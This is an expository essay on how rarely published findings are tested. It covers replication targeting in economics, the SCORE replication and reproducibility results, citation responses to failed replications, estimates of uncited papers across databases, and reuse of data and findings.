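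Articles with an author at a top-50 university were also more likely to be chosen for replication, by about four percentage points in the 2017 version. In the 2018 version, the gap was 17.5 points among articles with more than 78 citations. The replicators were usually less established. Mueller-Langer and colleagues compared the most prominent author on each side and found that 73% of the original authors worked at a top-50 university, versus 33% of the replicators.

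They also found that articles in higher-ranked journals were less likely to be targets, after allowing for citations and other characteristics. The 2017 version suggests, as an explanation, that replicators expect to find more errors where peer review is less strict. But the sample design could have produced this result, because every issue in the sample contains at least one replicated article, so a journal with long issues will almost automatically have a low share of them. The *American Economic Review* contributed 478 articles from 29 issues, or more than 16 per issue.

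In the raw counts, however, economists seem to test articles from the five most prestigious journals disproportionately often. These journals published 61 of the 130 replicated articles, or 47%, but only about 16% of the articles published from 2010 to 2020 in the leading journals that Ankel-Peters and colleagues listed in a 2022 version of their review. The comparison is rough because the periods and lists differ. Editors may be part of the reason, because 78.5% of the replications appeared in the same journal as the original article, and some journals publish far more replications than others.

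There is only weak evidence that requiring authors to disclose data and code leads to more replications. The 2017 version found no significant effect, and neither did the 2018 version when it used all the articles. When the 2018 version looked only at articles published since 2004, the year the first journal in the sample adopted a disclosure rule, such rules were associated with a 5.6 percentage point higher chance of replication.

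One reason for doubt is that 254 of the 286 articles under a rule came from the *American Economic Review*, although the effect remained after an adjustment for that journal. Also, if the rules worked by making replication easier, it should have mattered whether data or code was on the journal's website. It made a significant difference in only one of the three analyses, the one that treated the *American Economic Review* separately. Authors also often ignored the rules. For 102 of the 286 articles, the website had neither data nor code even though the data weren't proprietary.

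### Do checks go where errors would matter?

Testing only a few papers could be a sensible use of effort. An error in a paper that nobody relies on does little harm, and a researcher who checks it has less time for new work. Ankel-Peters and colleagues attribute to the economist Daniel Hamermesh the view that only influential studies need replicating. Mueller-Langer and colleagues think that replicators' private incentives to choose highly cited papers align well with society's interests, since those papers are the most likely to influence decision-makers. If so, 0.1% coverage might be enough, provided that replicators choose the most influential papers.

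Replicators favour influential papers. Sukhtankar's *Replications in development economics* (2017) also found that citations were the strongest predictor of replication. But after recoding earlier reviews, Ankel-Peters and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 4% of very influential economics papers had faced a policing replication, one that openly challenges the original.

The tests also come late. In the five most prestigious journals, an average of 6.7 years passed between an article and its replication. By then the article had about 100 citations, so many researchers had already had the chance to rely on it. If replicators choose articles for their citations, most tests will come after the damage that selective testing is supposed to prevent.

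Mueller-Langer and colleagues did not measure surprise, so it is harder to say whether replicators pick surprising findings. They discuss the idea that journals prefer replications with news value, which usually means refutations. If that preference were very strong, most published replications would contradict the original, but 61 of the 130 did and 69 at least partly supported it. Replicators could still be choosing surprising findings, some of which then hold up.

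There is better evidence that cost affects which kind of check researchers do. Of the 127 replications whose type Mueller-Langer and colleagues could classify, 68 used the original data, with either the original methods or new ones. In Sukhtankar's review, 12.5% of randomised trials had been replicated, compared with 6.2% of all papers. Repeating a trial is expensive, but re-analysing one is cheap if its data are available, and most of the replications in the review included a re-analysis. Part of the difference may come from the search, which drew on a replication series from 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. In biomedicine, where a check often means running the experiment again, Danchev and colleagues say that exact replications happen only on a small scale because they are expensive and bring little professional reward.

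How hard a paper is to replicate seems to matter less to whether replicators choose it. The 2017 version of the economics study found no significant effect when authors had collected their own data or used confidential data, but only about 15 articles used confidential data, too few to show much.

On this evidence, economists tend to check prominent papers, often without using new data. Such checks can find coding mistakes and results that depend on particular choices of analysis, but they are poor at detecting flukes of the original sample and may miss invented data altogether.

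Another defence of rare testing is that the threat of replication makes authors careful. Mueller-Langer and colleagues point out that the threat has to be credible, which requires some minimum amount of replication. Their figures suggest that economics was far below that minimum. Of 126,505 articles, 61 (about 0.05%) were refuted in these journals. If an author expected 100 citations and a refutation would remove all of them, the expected loss would be 0.05 citations. For an influential paper with a 4% chance of a challenge, half of which succeed, the expected loss would be two citations.

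This calculation may understate the threat, because embarrassment probably weighs on authors more than lost citations do. But it assumes that the original loses every citation, which is extreme. In FORRT's data, there is no apparent association between a replication's outcome and how often people cite the original afterwards, and originals keep gaining citations even after a failed replication. FORRT presents this pattern as descriptive only, because replicators don't choose their targets at random.

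### Attempts that nobody publishes

Everything so far leaves out unpublished tests, such as students' re-analyses of well-known papers in class. According to Weinerova and colleagues, PhD students often try to reproduce an earlier result before building on it, end up with "unpublishable null-results", and suspect they did something wrong.

Nobody knows how many attempts to test findings are never made public. Including working papers nearly doubled the share of studies counted as tested in Sukhtankar's review, but working papers are public, unlike a student's failed experiment.

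Missing attempts can also bias the record in either direction. Ankel-Peters and colleagues cite an argument that classroom re-analyses are more likely to be published when they contradict the original. Failed laboratory experiments, by contrast, are more likely to go unpublished. FORRT notes that CODECHECK certificates, which record computational checks, typically exist only for successful reproductions. No single correction would make the success rate representative in a database that combines all of these.

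The drug–gene study gives some idea of what the missing laboratory results might look like. Of the published findings, 93% agreed on the direction of the effect. In the robot experiments, only 41% of the effects held up across different cell types, doses and durations. Danchev and colleagues warn that the two percentages are not directly comparable, but they suspect that scientists leave results unpublished when they contradict published ones.

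They also compared each published claim with the robots' result. Each claim is only that expression goes up or down, so chance would produce a match about half the time. Among effects that held up across conditions, claims with one supporting paper matched 60% of the time. For claims that later gained strong support, the first paper to make the claim matched 72% of the time. The second figure is about twice as far above chance, even though both concern a single early paper.

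Danchev and colleagues' explanation is that many claims with only one paper were chance results, and that researchers who tried to repeat them would often have failed and not published the failure. Alternatively, scientists may be able to tell which claims are promising and ignore the rest. The data fit both explanations, because either way the literature contains one paper making the claim and nothing against it. If the first explanation is right, the absence of a second paper on an old and interesting claim is mild evidence against that claim, but judging how mild requires knowing how many laboratories would have wanted to use it. PsychFileDrawer, a website that collected replication attempts in psychology, including ones that would otherwise have gone unpublished, is now offline except for an archived copy.

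## What do systematic checks of published papers find?

Several recent projects avoid much of the selection that makes ordinary replications a poor guide to untested papers. They draw papers from a fixed set of journals, check as many as they can and report every result.

### Repeating studies with new data

The largest recent project of this kind to use new data is the replication arm of SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. Andrew Tyner and colleagues report the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They began with a random sample of 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018, spread across 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication and looked for teams with the expertise and resources to do it. Teams started replicating 198 papers and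 finished 164.

Most papers contributed one claim and some contributed several, for a total of 274. Each team sent its plan to independent reviewers, including an original author if one agreed, and registered the plan before starting. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not used.

A replication counted as successful if its result was statistically significant and followed the same pattern as the original. By convention, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. On this criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. When each paper counted equally, the success rate was 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). In 40.4% of papers the replication found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

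The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted most of them to correlation coefficients, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, and four out of five papers had a smaller effect in the replication.

The success rate depends a lot on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the original and replication results and testing whether the combined effect is significant, so an inflated original result makes success more likely. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval. An original can fail that test even when both studies show an effect, if the replication's is much smaller or larger. When replicators gave their own opinion,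 they almost always followed statistical significance.

The 3,900 papers represent those 62 journals well, but the 164 replicated papers are less representative, because feasibility decided which eligible papers got a team. Psychology made up about a quarter of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications, while education fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Expensive studies are presumably underrepresented, and Tyner and colleagues note that one could argue they are more replicable, less replicable or about the same. The journals are also fairly prominent, and the project left out qualitative research and claims that there was no effect. The result matches earlier projects in these fields, in which roughly half of several hundred well-powered replications succeeded.

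### Does a failed replication mean that the original was wrong?

A replication can fail because of mistakes, unnoticed differences from the original study, or bad luck in the sample. Bad luck is a more plausible explanation when the replication has low statistical power, meaning a low chance of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size exists.

If the original studies measured their effects correctly, the SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect them, so few should have failed by chance. If the true effects are smaller, the power was lower. The table gives approximate power for two sample sizes, 206 people (the median in the original studies whose effects could be expressed as correlations) and 545 people (the median in their replications). Only results in the claimed direction count as successes.

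| True correlation | Chance of success with 206 people | Chance of success with 545 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 65% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A failed replication with 545 people is therefore very strong evidence against a correlation of 0.25, but much weaker evidence against one of 0.10. A researcher who began by thinking correlations of 0.10 and zero equally likely should still give the effect about a 27% chance of being real after the failure. If the researcher had instead thought 0.25 and zero equally likely, the chance would be well under 1%. So a large failed replication can discredit the published size of an effect without ruling out a small one.

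Tyner and colleagues did allow for some inflation in the original effect sizes. They calculated that the typical replication with new data had 94.5% power to detect an effect three-quarters as large as the original. But the median effect in the replications was two-fifths of the original median, and the power to detect an effect of that size would be considerably lower.

### How low power and selective publication lower the success rate

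Published effects tend to be too large because journals prefer significant results. In a study of 206 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, only studies that overestimate it by chance will reach that threshold.

Suppose 1,000 teams each study a different effect, and each effect has a true correlation of 0.10. With 206 participants each, about 300 teams will get a significant result and publish it, and the other 700 won't publish. The average published correlation will be about 0.18. If replicators then test the 300 published claims with 545 people each, about 65% of the replications will succeed and the rest will fail, even though every published claim is true.

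A replication planned around a published effect size can have too few participants if the true effect is smaller. A study needs about 320 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size will detect it only 43% of the time.

The SCORE papers show evidence of this kind of selection. Tyner and colleagues extracted 3,066 results from 200 of the papers without requiring them to be significant, and 89.6% were. The project then replicated only positive results, so some decline was to be expected even if every original study had been done well.

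The share of claims that are true can therefore differ from the 49% success rate. If every true effect were as large as published, about 48% of the claims would have to be true to produce that rate. If every true effect were a correlation of 0.10 and every replication had 545 participants, about 75% would have to be true. The 75% is probably too high, because 0.10 is the median correlation across all the replications, including those of false claims. The share of claims with a real effect may lie between the two figures, though real studies vary far more than this calculation allows.

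The project found opposing patterns in 9.7% of papers, which low power and selection cannot fully explain. Chance produces a significant result in the opposite direction only 2.5% of the time if an effect is exactly zero, and almost never if the effect is real but small. Some of these papers may have tested complicated predictions, in which a pattern can differ without reversing. The others suggest that the two studies differed, for example in population or period, or that one of them contained a mistake.

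### Newer psychology papers

The SCORE papers are at least eight years old, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and registering study plans. Clearer Thinking's Transparent Replications project repeats studies from recent papers drawn at random from leading psychology journals. *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* reports that 10 of the first 12 studies the project repeated (83%) replicated completely or mostly. The psychologists the team surveyed had predicted 55%.

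Ten successes in only 12 studies are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The 12 exclude one paper whose methods the team found too flawed to attempt a replication. Two of the 12 studies came from a single paper, so counting by paper and treating the flawed one as a failure gives nine successes out of 12. As in SCORE, ethics, logistics and cost limited which papers the team could select. Psychology may well have improved, but these results are only weak evidence of it.

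Clearer Thinking attributes one of the two failures to low power in its own replication and does not count it against the original. It attributes the other to an unusual feature of the original sample, which the original authors had noticed but which affected the result in a way they had not expected. It found no result that it believed was seriously distorted by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses, or collecting more data, until something becomes statistically significant.

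The team found many problems that a replication does not reveal. Eight of the 12 papers contained errors or imprecise descriptions, such as miscalculated variables, the wrong statistical test and mistakes in key questions put to participants. The team considered these problems major in three papers. Seven papers overstated the importance of their results to some degree, for example by generalising too far or neglecting other explanations. Only two papers had neither kind of problem. One paper scored five out of five for replicability but one out of five for clarity, the team's rating of how accurate an impression readers would get.

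### Rerunning the original analysis

SCORE had a second arm for computational reproduction, which Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They tried to obtain the data for a random sample of 600 papers from the same 62 journals and the same ten years. Only 144 papers (24.0%) had data available. For 38 others, the team could rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

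They assessed 143 papers. In 53.6% of them, every number they checked came out exactly as published. In 73.5% the numbers were at least approximately right, meaning within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. The outcome depended heavily on what the original authors had shared. The accepted manuscript, which has slightly different totals from the published article, gives a breakdown by what the analysts had to work with:

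| What the analysts had | Papers | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 40 | 11% | 38% |

The last row is a poor measure of error, because an analyst who has to guess how the authors cleaned the data may get a different number even if the paper contains no mistake. But even in the first row, where the analysts had all the materials, they could not approximately match an eighth of the papers.

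The larger problem is that most of the 600 papers were difficult or impossible to check. The team confirmed about 105 (17.5%) at least approximately. For most of the others, nobody knows whether the published numbers are right. By the manuscript's count, data were available for 54% of political science papers but only 3% of education papers.

### Economics and political science

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) checked 110 papers from 2022 and 2023, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. They came from 12 leading journals, all of which require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible, close to the 88% that Miske and colleagues found where they had both data and code.

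The papers were not a random sample. Most teams chose one from a short list of about five in their own subfield, often because of its methods, its journal or the time the work would take. Only 3.6% said they chose a paper because of their existing beliefs about whether its results would hold up. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that their figure is an upper bound for the field because all the papers came from journals that require data sharing.

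A paper can be reproducible and still contain mistakes, because faulty code gives the same faulty answer each time it runs. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. Some of these errors did not affect the conclusions. The serious ones included datasets with large numbers of duplicated observations, and a study that mislabelled the main treatment variable for many or all of its observations. The true share is probably higher than 25%, because many authors did not provide the raw data or the code that cleaned it, so the teams could not check for errors made at that stage.

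In the teams' robustness checks, 72% of the originally significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. The share was 78% when the teams changed the control variables, 64% when they changed which observations to include, and 45% when they changed how the outcome was measured, although only 96 re-analyses made that last change. (The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), gave an overall figure of about 70% over 5,511 re-analyses.)

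All but 3.6% of the papers lost at least one significant result, but only three lost all of them. The median effect in the re-analyses was 99% as large as the published effect, a much better result than in SCORE's replications with new data. But a re-analysis uses the same data, so it doesn't correct effects that were inflated by chance in the original sample.

Two further results suggest that even the 72% is too favourable. More experienced teams found lower robustness, which Brodeur and colleagues interpret as a sign that these teams were better at spotting fragile results. If so, equally experienced teams would have found more problems in the other papers. The number of published estimates also jumped sharply just above the threshold for significance, with no such jump in the re-analyses, as one would expect if authors or journals had favoured versions of an analysis that were just significant.

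When teams added new data, such as a more recent wave of a survey, 87% of significant results held up. This rate is hard to compare directly with SCORE's 49% because the papers are newer, the teams chose where to add data, and several of the 370 re-analyses may come from the same paper.

A third study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), chose its papers more systematically, drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. It gave one claim from each, along with the original data, to at least five independent analysts. The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, found no effect or an inconclusive result 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. Only 34% of their numerical estimates were within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which measures effect size in standard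 deviations. Analysts who confirm a finding may therefore still disagree about its size.

### Do researchers cite a paper less after it fails to replicate?

A test can protect later researchers only if they hear about it and act on it. One way to check whether they do is to see if citations of the original paper fall after a failed replication.

In psychology, citations fall only slightly after a failed replication. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles that selective journals published in 2008 and that had replication attempts published in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations of the original by an average of 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, which was not significantly different from zero. Less than 3% of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication, so most citing authors either did not know about it or did not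 think it worth mentioning.

*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* also reports little evidence of any adjustment, from 95 replications in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. That project is the 2015 effort to replicate 100 studies from 2008, so the two analyses must use nearly the same papers, and their agreement adds little evidence.

A larger sample did show a decline. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covers 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimates that their citations fell by an average of 14% over a 14-year period after publication. The decline grew with time, so studies that stop a few years after the replication may have measured only its beginning. The two estimates are closer than they look, because the papers still kept an average of 86% of their citations.

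The most detailed work in economics, *Is economics self-correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025), examined all 56 comments published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2020. The comments averaged seven citations a year, while the original papers averaged 74 a year after the comments appeared. Even in the *Review* and two sister journals that publish surveys and essays for economists generally, only 41 of 205 references to the original papers also mentioned the comment.

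Ankel-Peters and colleagues found no visible fall in citations of the original papers, even when the comment raised substantive problems. They relied on graphs rather than a formal test, and could easily have missed a reduction of 5% to 14%. They reason that if science corrected itself effectively, a serious challenge in a leading journal would produce an obvious change. They also describe a statistical study of 204 replications in economics, in which Coupé and Reed compared replicated papers with similar unreplicated papers and found no citation penalty either.

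Some of this persistence is reasonable. After a failed replication, there is still a fair chance that a smaller effect exists, and a paper with a flawed result may be worth citing for its method or question. Experts also disagree about what a challenge has shown. The original authors replied to 37 of the 56 comments, and when Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed authors on both sides, they often found no consensus on whether the original contribution survived. But such disagreement is a reason to cite both papers, and most economists cite only the original.

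Robert Moffitt, a former editor of the *Review*, suggested that many critics would rather write a new paper that challenges the old one, openly or by implication, than submit a comment. Counts of comments don't include these corrections.

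## How many papers are never cited or reused?

Few findings are formally tested, so most errors could only come to light through later work that uses the paper. Such work usually cites the paper, so a paper with no citations has probably had little of this checking. Uncitedness, the share of papers with no recorded citation after a stated time in a stated database, is therefore a rough guide to how much of the literature later researchers have not used. Estimates for all fields combined range from under 10% to 66%, mainly because researchers count different kinds of document, use different databases and wait for different lengths of time.

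### Where the high estimates came from

Many of the high estimates go back to two news items in *Science* by the journalist David Hamilton. The first, *Publishing by -- and for? -- the Numbers* (Hamilton, 1990), reported that 55% of papers from 1981 to 1985 had no citations five years after publication. The figure came from David Pendlebury, an analyst at the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), whose database later became the Web of Science. Hamilton asked nearly 20 academics and officials about it, and most saw reason for concern. Maxine Singer, president of the Carnegie Institution, objected that it is hard to evaluate a number without knowing what is in it.

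The second item, Hamilton's *Research Papers* (1991), gave the uncited rate by field for papers from 1984, counting citations up to 1988. Some results should have raised suspicions. In developmental biology, 61.5% of papers were uncited, but in biochemistry and molecular biology only 19.4% were. The rate was 95.5% in history and 92.1% in philosophy, but 29.2% in the history and philosophy of science.

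Two months after the second item, Pendlebury (1991), in *Science, Citation, and Funding*, explained that the figures covered everything in the indexed journals, including meeting abstracts, editorials, obituaries and letters. Few authors would ever cite such items. He then gave the rates for articles alone:

| Field | Items that were abstracts, editorials, letters and the like | All items uncited after four years | Articles uncited after four years |
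|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences | 27% | 47.4% | 22.4% |
| Social sciences | 48% | 74.7% | 48.0% |
| Arts and humanities | 69% | 98.0% | 93.1% |

Abstracts, editorials and letters account for most, but not all, of the difference. Even if every such item in the sciences had gone uncited, along with 22.4% of everything else, the total would be about 43%, not 47.4%. The articles-only count probably also left out notes, short papers that researchers cite less often. The rate was lower still for science articles by US authors, at 14.7%, compared with about 28% for those by authors elsewhere.

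The 90% figure has even weaker support. It appeared in 2007 in the opening paragraph of a magazine article by the information scientist Lokman Meho. Meho told Dahlia Remler, a professor of public affairs who asked him about it, that the editor had written that paragraph and, as far as he could recall, had taken the figures from a lecture.

Researchers still cite these sources. In *Myth busted*, Harzing (2025) examined ten recent papers that cite Hamilton's first item and found that seven repeated the claim, though two of those also refuted it with their own data. Some authors changed "not cited within five years" to "never cited". When Eugene Garfield, who founded ISI's citation index, repeated Pendlebury's corrections in 1998, only five of the 52 articles that later cited him represented his message accurately. Some articles even cited the corrections as evidence that most papers go uncited.

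### Current estimates for journal articles

The standard correction is a 2017 *Nature* feature by the journalist Richard Van Noorden, based on Web of Science records. Of the 39 million papers in the database from 1900 to 2015, about 21% had no citations. Neuroskeptic's *The Sad World of Uncited Papers* puts the share at about 20% for papers from 1980 and under 10% for recent ones. Even 10% is probably too high, because the database misses citations in books, patents and journals it does not cover.

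The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price estimated in 1965 that about 10% of papers are never cited, according to Nicolaisen and Frandsen's *Zero Impact* (2019). The estimated uncited share of Nobel laureates' publications has also fallen, from 10% or more in an earlier study to the 0.3% Van Noorden found. Nicolaisen and Frandsen describe a study that traced the higher rate to editorials and similar items, as with Hamilton's figures.

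Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, used a stricter measure. They gave each article ten years to be cited and excluded self-citations and citations from the year of publication. By this measure, the share of uncited articles in the Web of Science fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Van Noorden's figure for 1980 papers is 20%, probably because he allowed 37 years instead of ten and because Kozlowski and colleagues excluded some citations.

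Pendlebury told Hamilton that self-citations make up 5% to 20% of all citations. Kozlowski and colleagues found that excluding them substantially raises the share of uncited papers. The count without self-citations is more useful for judging how often papers are exposed to checking, because authors seldom reveal their own mistakes, as the toxicology claims described earlier suggest.

### Why the share has fallen

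A simple model fits the decline surprisingly well. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2008), in *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions*, analysed 25 million papers and 600 million references from 1900 to 2006. They treated each paper's first citation as a matter of chance. Suppose that a field publishes A papers in a year, and that authors then produce R references over the next two years. The share of the A papers still uncited after those two years is approximately

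share uncited = e^(−β × R/A)

β is the proportion of references distributed as if authors had picked them at random from that year's papers. Wallace and colleagues estimated it at 0.014 for the natural sciences and engineering and 0.016 for medicine, and found that it hardly changed in a century. With a β of 0.014, about 50% of papers would be uncited after two years if each paper had 50 references, and about 25% if each had 100.

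In the model, uncitedness depends on how many references later papers contain. It rose for papers published just before the two world wars because few later papers appeared to cite them. It fell after 1980 mainly because the average reference list almost doubled in length by 2004. Researchers might now read and use more of the literature, but uncitedness would also fall if they simply listed more papers. The decline is therefore only weak evidence that a larger share of papers is really checked.

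Under the model, if output grows steadily, a smaller share of papers should go uncited, because each year's papers have more later papers to cite them. This also counts against the common view that Hamilton's figures were high because scientists publish too much.

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for other causes. The uncited share also fell in journals that the database had covered throughout, so the decline was not just a result of adding new journals. They then removed each region's papers in turn and recalculated the uncited share. They concluded that the growing output of Europe and Asia explains much of the fall, since papers from those regions supply many of the references to articles cited only once. This is compatible with the earlier model, because it explains where many of the extra references came from.

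### How long to wait

The share of papers that are uncited depends partly on how long they have had to collect citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) counted Google Scholar citations in May 2026 for every paper from a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence. Of the 147 papers from 2025, 128 (87%) had none. The share was 35% for 2024 and levelled off at around 12% for papers at least three years old. Of the 57 papers from 2015, three were still uncited.

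*Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) argues that the share of uncited papers depends so strongly on how long one waits that it is unclear whether it ever settles at a fixed value. Nicolaisen and Frandsen mention a study of demography in which uncited articles were no less likely to gain a first citation as they got older. "Never cited" therefore always means "not cited yet", although a first citation after 20 years does little to protect anyone who relied on the paper in the meantime.

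Counting citations soon after publication also exaggerates the differences between fields. Of the seven fields in Nicolaisen and Frandsen's Scopus data, the arts and humanities had the largest share of articles from 1996 to 2015 that were still uncited in December 2018. For articles from 1996 to 2000, which had had at least 18 years to be cited, the arts and humanities ranked in the middle.

### Why broad databases report that most papers are uncited

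New databases that try to include everything have again produced estimates of more than half. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues, 2024) found that 66% of the 168.2 million works from 2000 to 2022 in OpenAlex, a free database, had no citations. Oleg Ruchayskiy, the chief executive of Prophy, reports 53% for the company's own index of 172 million items. After the company removed supplementary files and front matter (such as tables of contents), the share was still 49.2%. Ruchayskiy's *Scientific Silence* also reports 56.7% from a check in OpenAlex.

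One reason for such high rates is that a database can only record a citation if it has the citing paper's reference list. Alperin and colleagues found that 67% of the works in OpenAlex had no references listed. They suspect that most of these works do contain references, but that OpenAlex did not have them. OpenAlex also records fewer citations than Scopus for almost every country, although it includes far more works.

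If two-thirds of reference lists are missing, R in the formula from Wallace and colleagues falls to a third of its true value, and the uncited share rises to the cube root of its true value. A true uncited share of 10% would then appear as 46%, and one of 20% as 58%. This calculation is rough, since the formula is for two-year waits and the missing lists are assumed to be as long as the others. But it suggests that missing references could account for most of the gap between the Web of Science and OpenAlex.

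Broad databases also contain more items that few researchers would cite. OpenAlex labels 82% of its works as articles, but that includes works whose type it could not determine. Its 66% figure also includes works from 2022, which were less than two years old when Alperin and colleagues collected their data.

The share of papers that go uncited has fallen in measures that keep the database and the waiting time fixed. Ruchayskiy concludes that the problem is growing because his 53% is higher than an estimate of about 18% from 2018. That comparison doesn't show growth, because the 18% counts papers still uncited after ten years, while his figure includes papers of all ages in a much broader index.

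Still, the true uncited rate outside the selective databases is probably higher than 10%. Selective databases include a journal partly because researchers cite it, and much of the literature they leave out is in languages or places that other researchers rarely look at. For that literature, the OpenAlex figure is too high and the Web of Science figure is too low. Nobody can say how much the two errors differ in size without better reference data.

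### Differences between fields and kinds of document

The largest comparison, by Nicolaisen and Frandsen, covers 29.5 million documents in Scopus from 1996 to 2015. About 25% of them had not been cited by December 2018. The study also gives rates by field and document type, some of which are below.

| Field | Articles | Conference papers | Book chapters | Letters | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
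| Physics and astronomy | 11% | 51% | 64% | 31% | 50% |
| Computer science | 16% | 33% | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 35% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| Medicine | 18% | 36% | 66% | 44% | 64% |
| Engineering | 20% | 40% | 54% | 63% | 86% |
| Social sciences | 22% | 44% | 49% | 82% | 65% |
| Arts and humanities | 33% | 29% | 50% | 79% | 72% |

The share of papers that go uncited often depends more on the type of document than on the field. A physics conference paper is nearly five times as likely to be uncited as a physics article. Conference papers make up 60% of the computer science documents but only 18.5% of the physics documents, so a difference between the two fields' overall uncited rates would partly reflect how they publish.

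The figures for the humanities vary most. Pendlebury's 93.1% for 1984 and the 33% in the table both describe uncited articles, but the second count allowed up to 22 years for citations and used a different database. Researchers in the humanities often publish in books and cite books, which journal databases cover poorly. In a study by Harzing and Satu Alakangas at the University of Melbourne, humanities scholars had 2% as many citations as life scientists in the Web of Science, but 19% as many in Google Scholar. Social Science Space's *how few papers ever get cited its bad but not that bad* (2014) gives widely quoted uncited rates of 12% in medicine, 27% in the natural sciences, 32% in the social sciences and 82% in the humanities. Remler, who wrote the piece, cautions that such rates depend on how long papers have had to be cited, when they were published and what counts as a citation.

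Within a field, prominent journals and conferences have very few uncited papers. Plantae's *Plant Cell papers get cited* reports that five of about 5,700 research and review articles in *The Plant Cell*, a leading journal, had no citations as of May 2017. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that 32 papers (1.5%) from a set of computer systems conferences had no citations after five years, compared with 33% in the table for computer science conferences in general.

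Papers that are never published in a journal or conference are more likely to go uncited. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) examined computer science preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. In Google Scholar, 37.2% of those that stayed preprints had no citations, compared with 11.0% of those that a journal or conference later published. This may be because reviewers rejected the weaker papers or because readers look mainly at published ones. A preprint that stays unpublished misses peer review and is also more likely to miss the checking that comes with later use.

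Harzing found just over 4,000 management articles from 2020 in the Web of Science, of which 134 (3.3%) were uncited by September 2025. The rate fell to 2.9% when she excluded articles under five pages, to 1.1% when she also kept only journals from English-speaking countries, and to 0.17% when she checked the remaining articles in Google Scholar. But excluding journals from other countries removes many of the papers that people are least likely to find, and 36 of the 115 uncited longer articles came from two such journals. The 3.3% is the better estimate for the field, although it also comes from a selective database.

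### Reuse of data and software

A more direct approach is to count how often researchers reuse something from an earlier study. To reuse data, they must first obtain it, which SCORE could not do for most of the papers it sampled.

Gene-expression research is a favourable case for data reuse, because its journals have long expected authors to deposit data in public archives. Piwowar and Vision (2013), in *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, searched the full text of papers for the code numbers of datasets in two of these archives. They estimated that other researchers had reused 20% of the datasets deposited between 2003 and 2007, a figure they called very conservative. Up to 80% may therefore have had no outside user, but the search would have missed anyone who credited the original paper without giving the code number. Reusing data can reveal mislabelled samples or impossible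 values that a reader of the article would not see.

People often use software without citing it. More than 11,000 articles mention Publish or Perish, Harzing's program for analysing citations, but only just over 2,000 list it in their references, even though its download page asks users to cite it. A citation count would miss about four-fifths of the articles that name the program, as well as any users who don't mention it. Harzing expects that other research tools fare worse.

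### Links to patents and treatments

Some findings matter mainly outside research, to people who have no reason to write papers. Ahmadpour and Jones (2017), in *The dual frontier*, measured how many citation steps separate 32 million research articles from 4.8 million US patents. An article cited by a patent is one step away from it, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on.

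They found that chains of citations link 80% of cited articles to a later patent, and 61% of patents to an earlier article. The 80% doesn't show that most research ends up in inventions that would fail if it were wrong, because it leaves out uncited articles and the typical distance was two to four steps. Suppose a patent cites an engineering paper that cites a review of stress research, and the review mentions the power-pose experiment. The experiment is three steps from the patent, but the invention would work equally well if posture had no effect on anyone. An inventor may have relied on an article one step away, but a link of three or four steps is almost no evidence that anyone tested the finding.

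Medicine offers a stricter measure, because a treatment has to go through trials. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed 101 articles that appeared in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each had clearly stated that its finding promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By 2002:

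- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.
- 19 had led to a trial with a positive result.
- Five had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use.
- One had led to a treatment that doctors used extensively for its licensed purpose.

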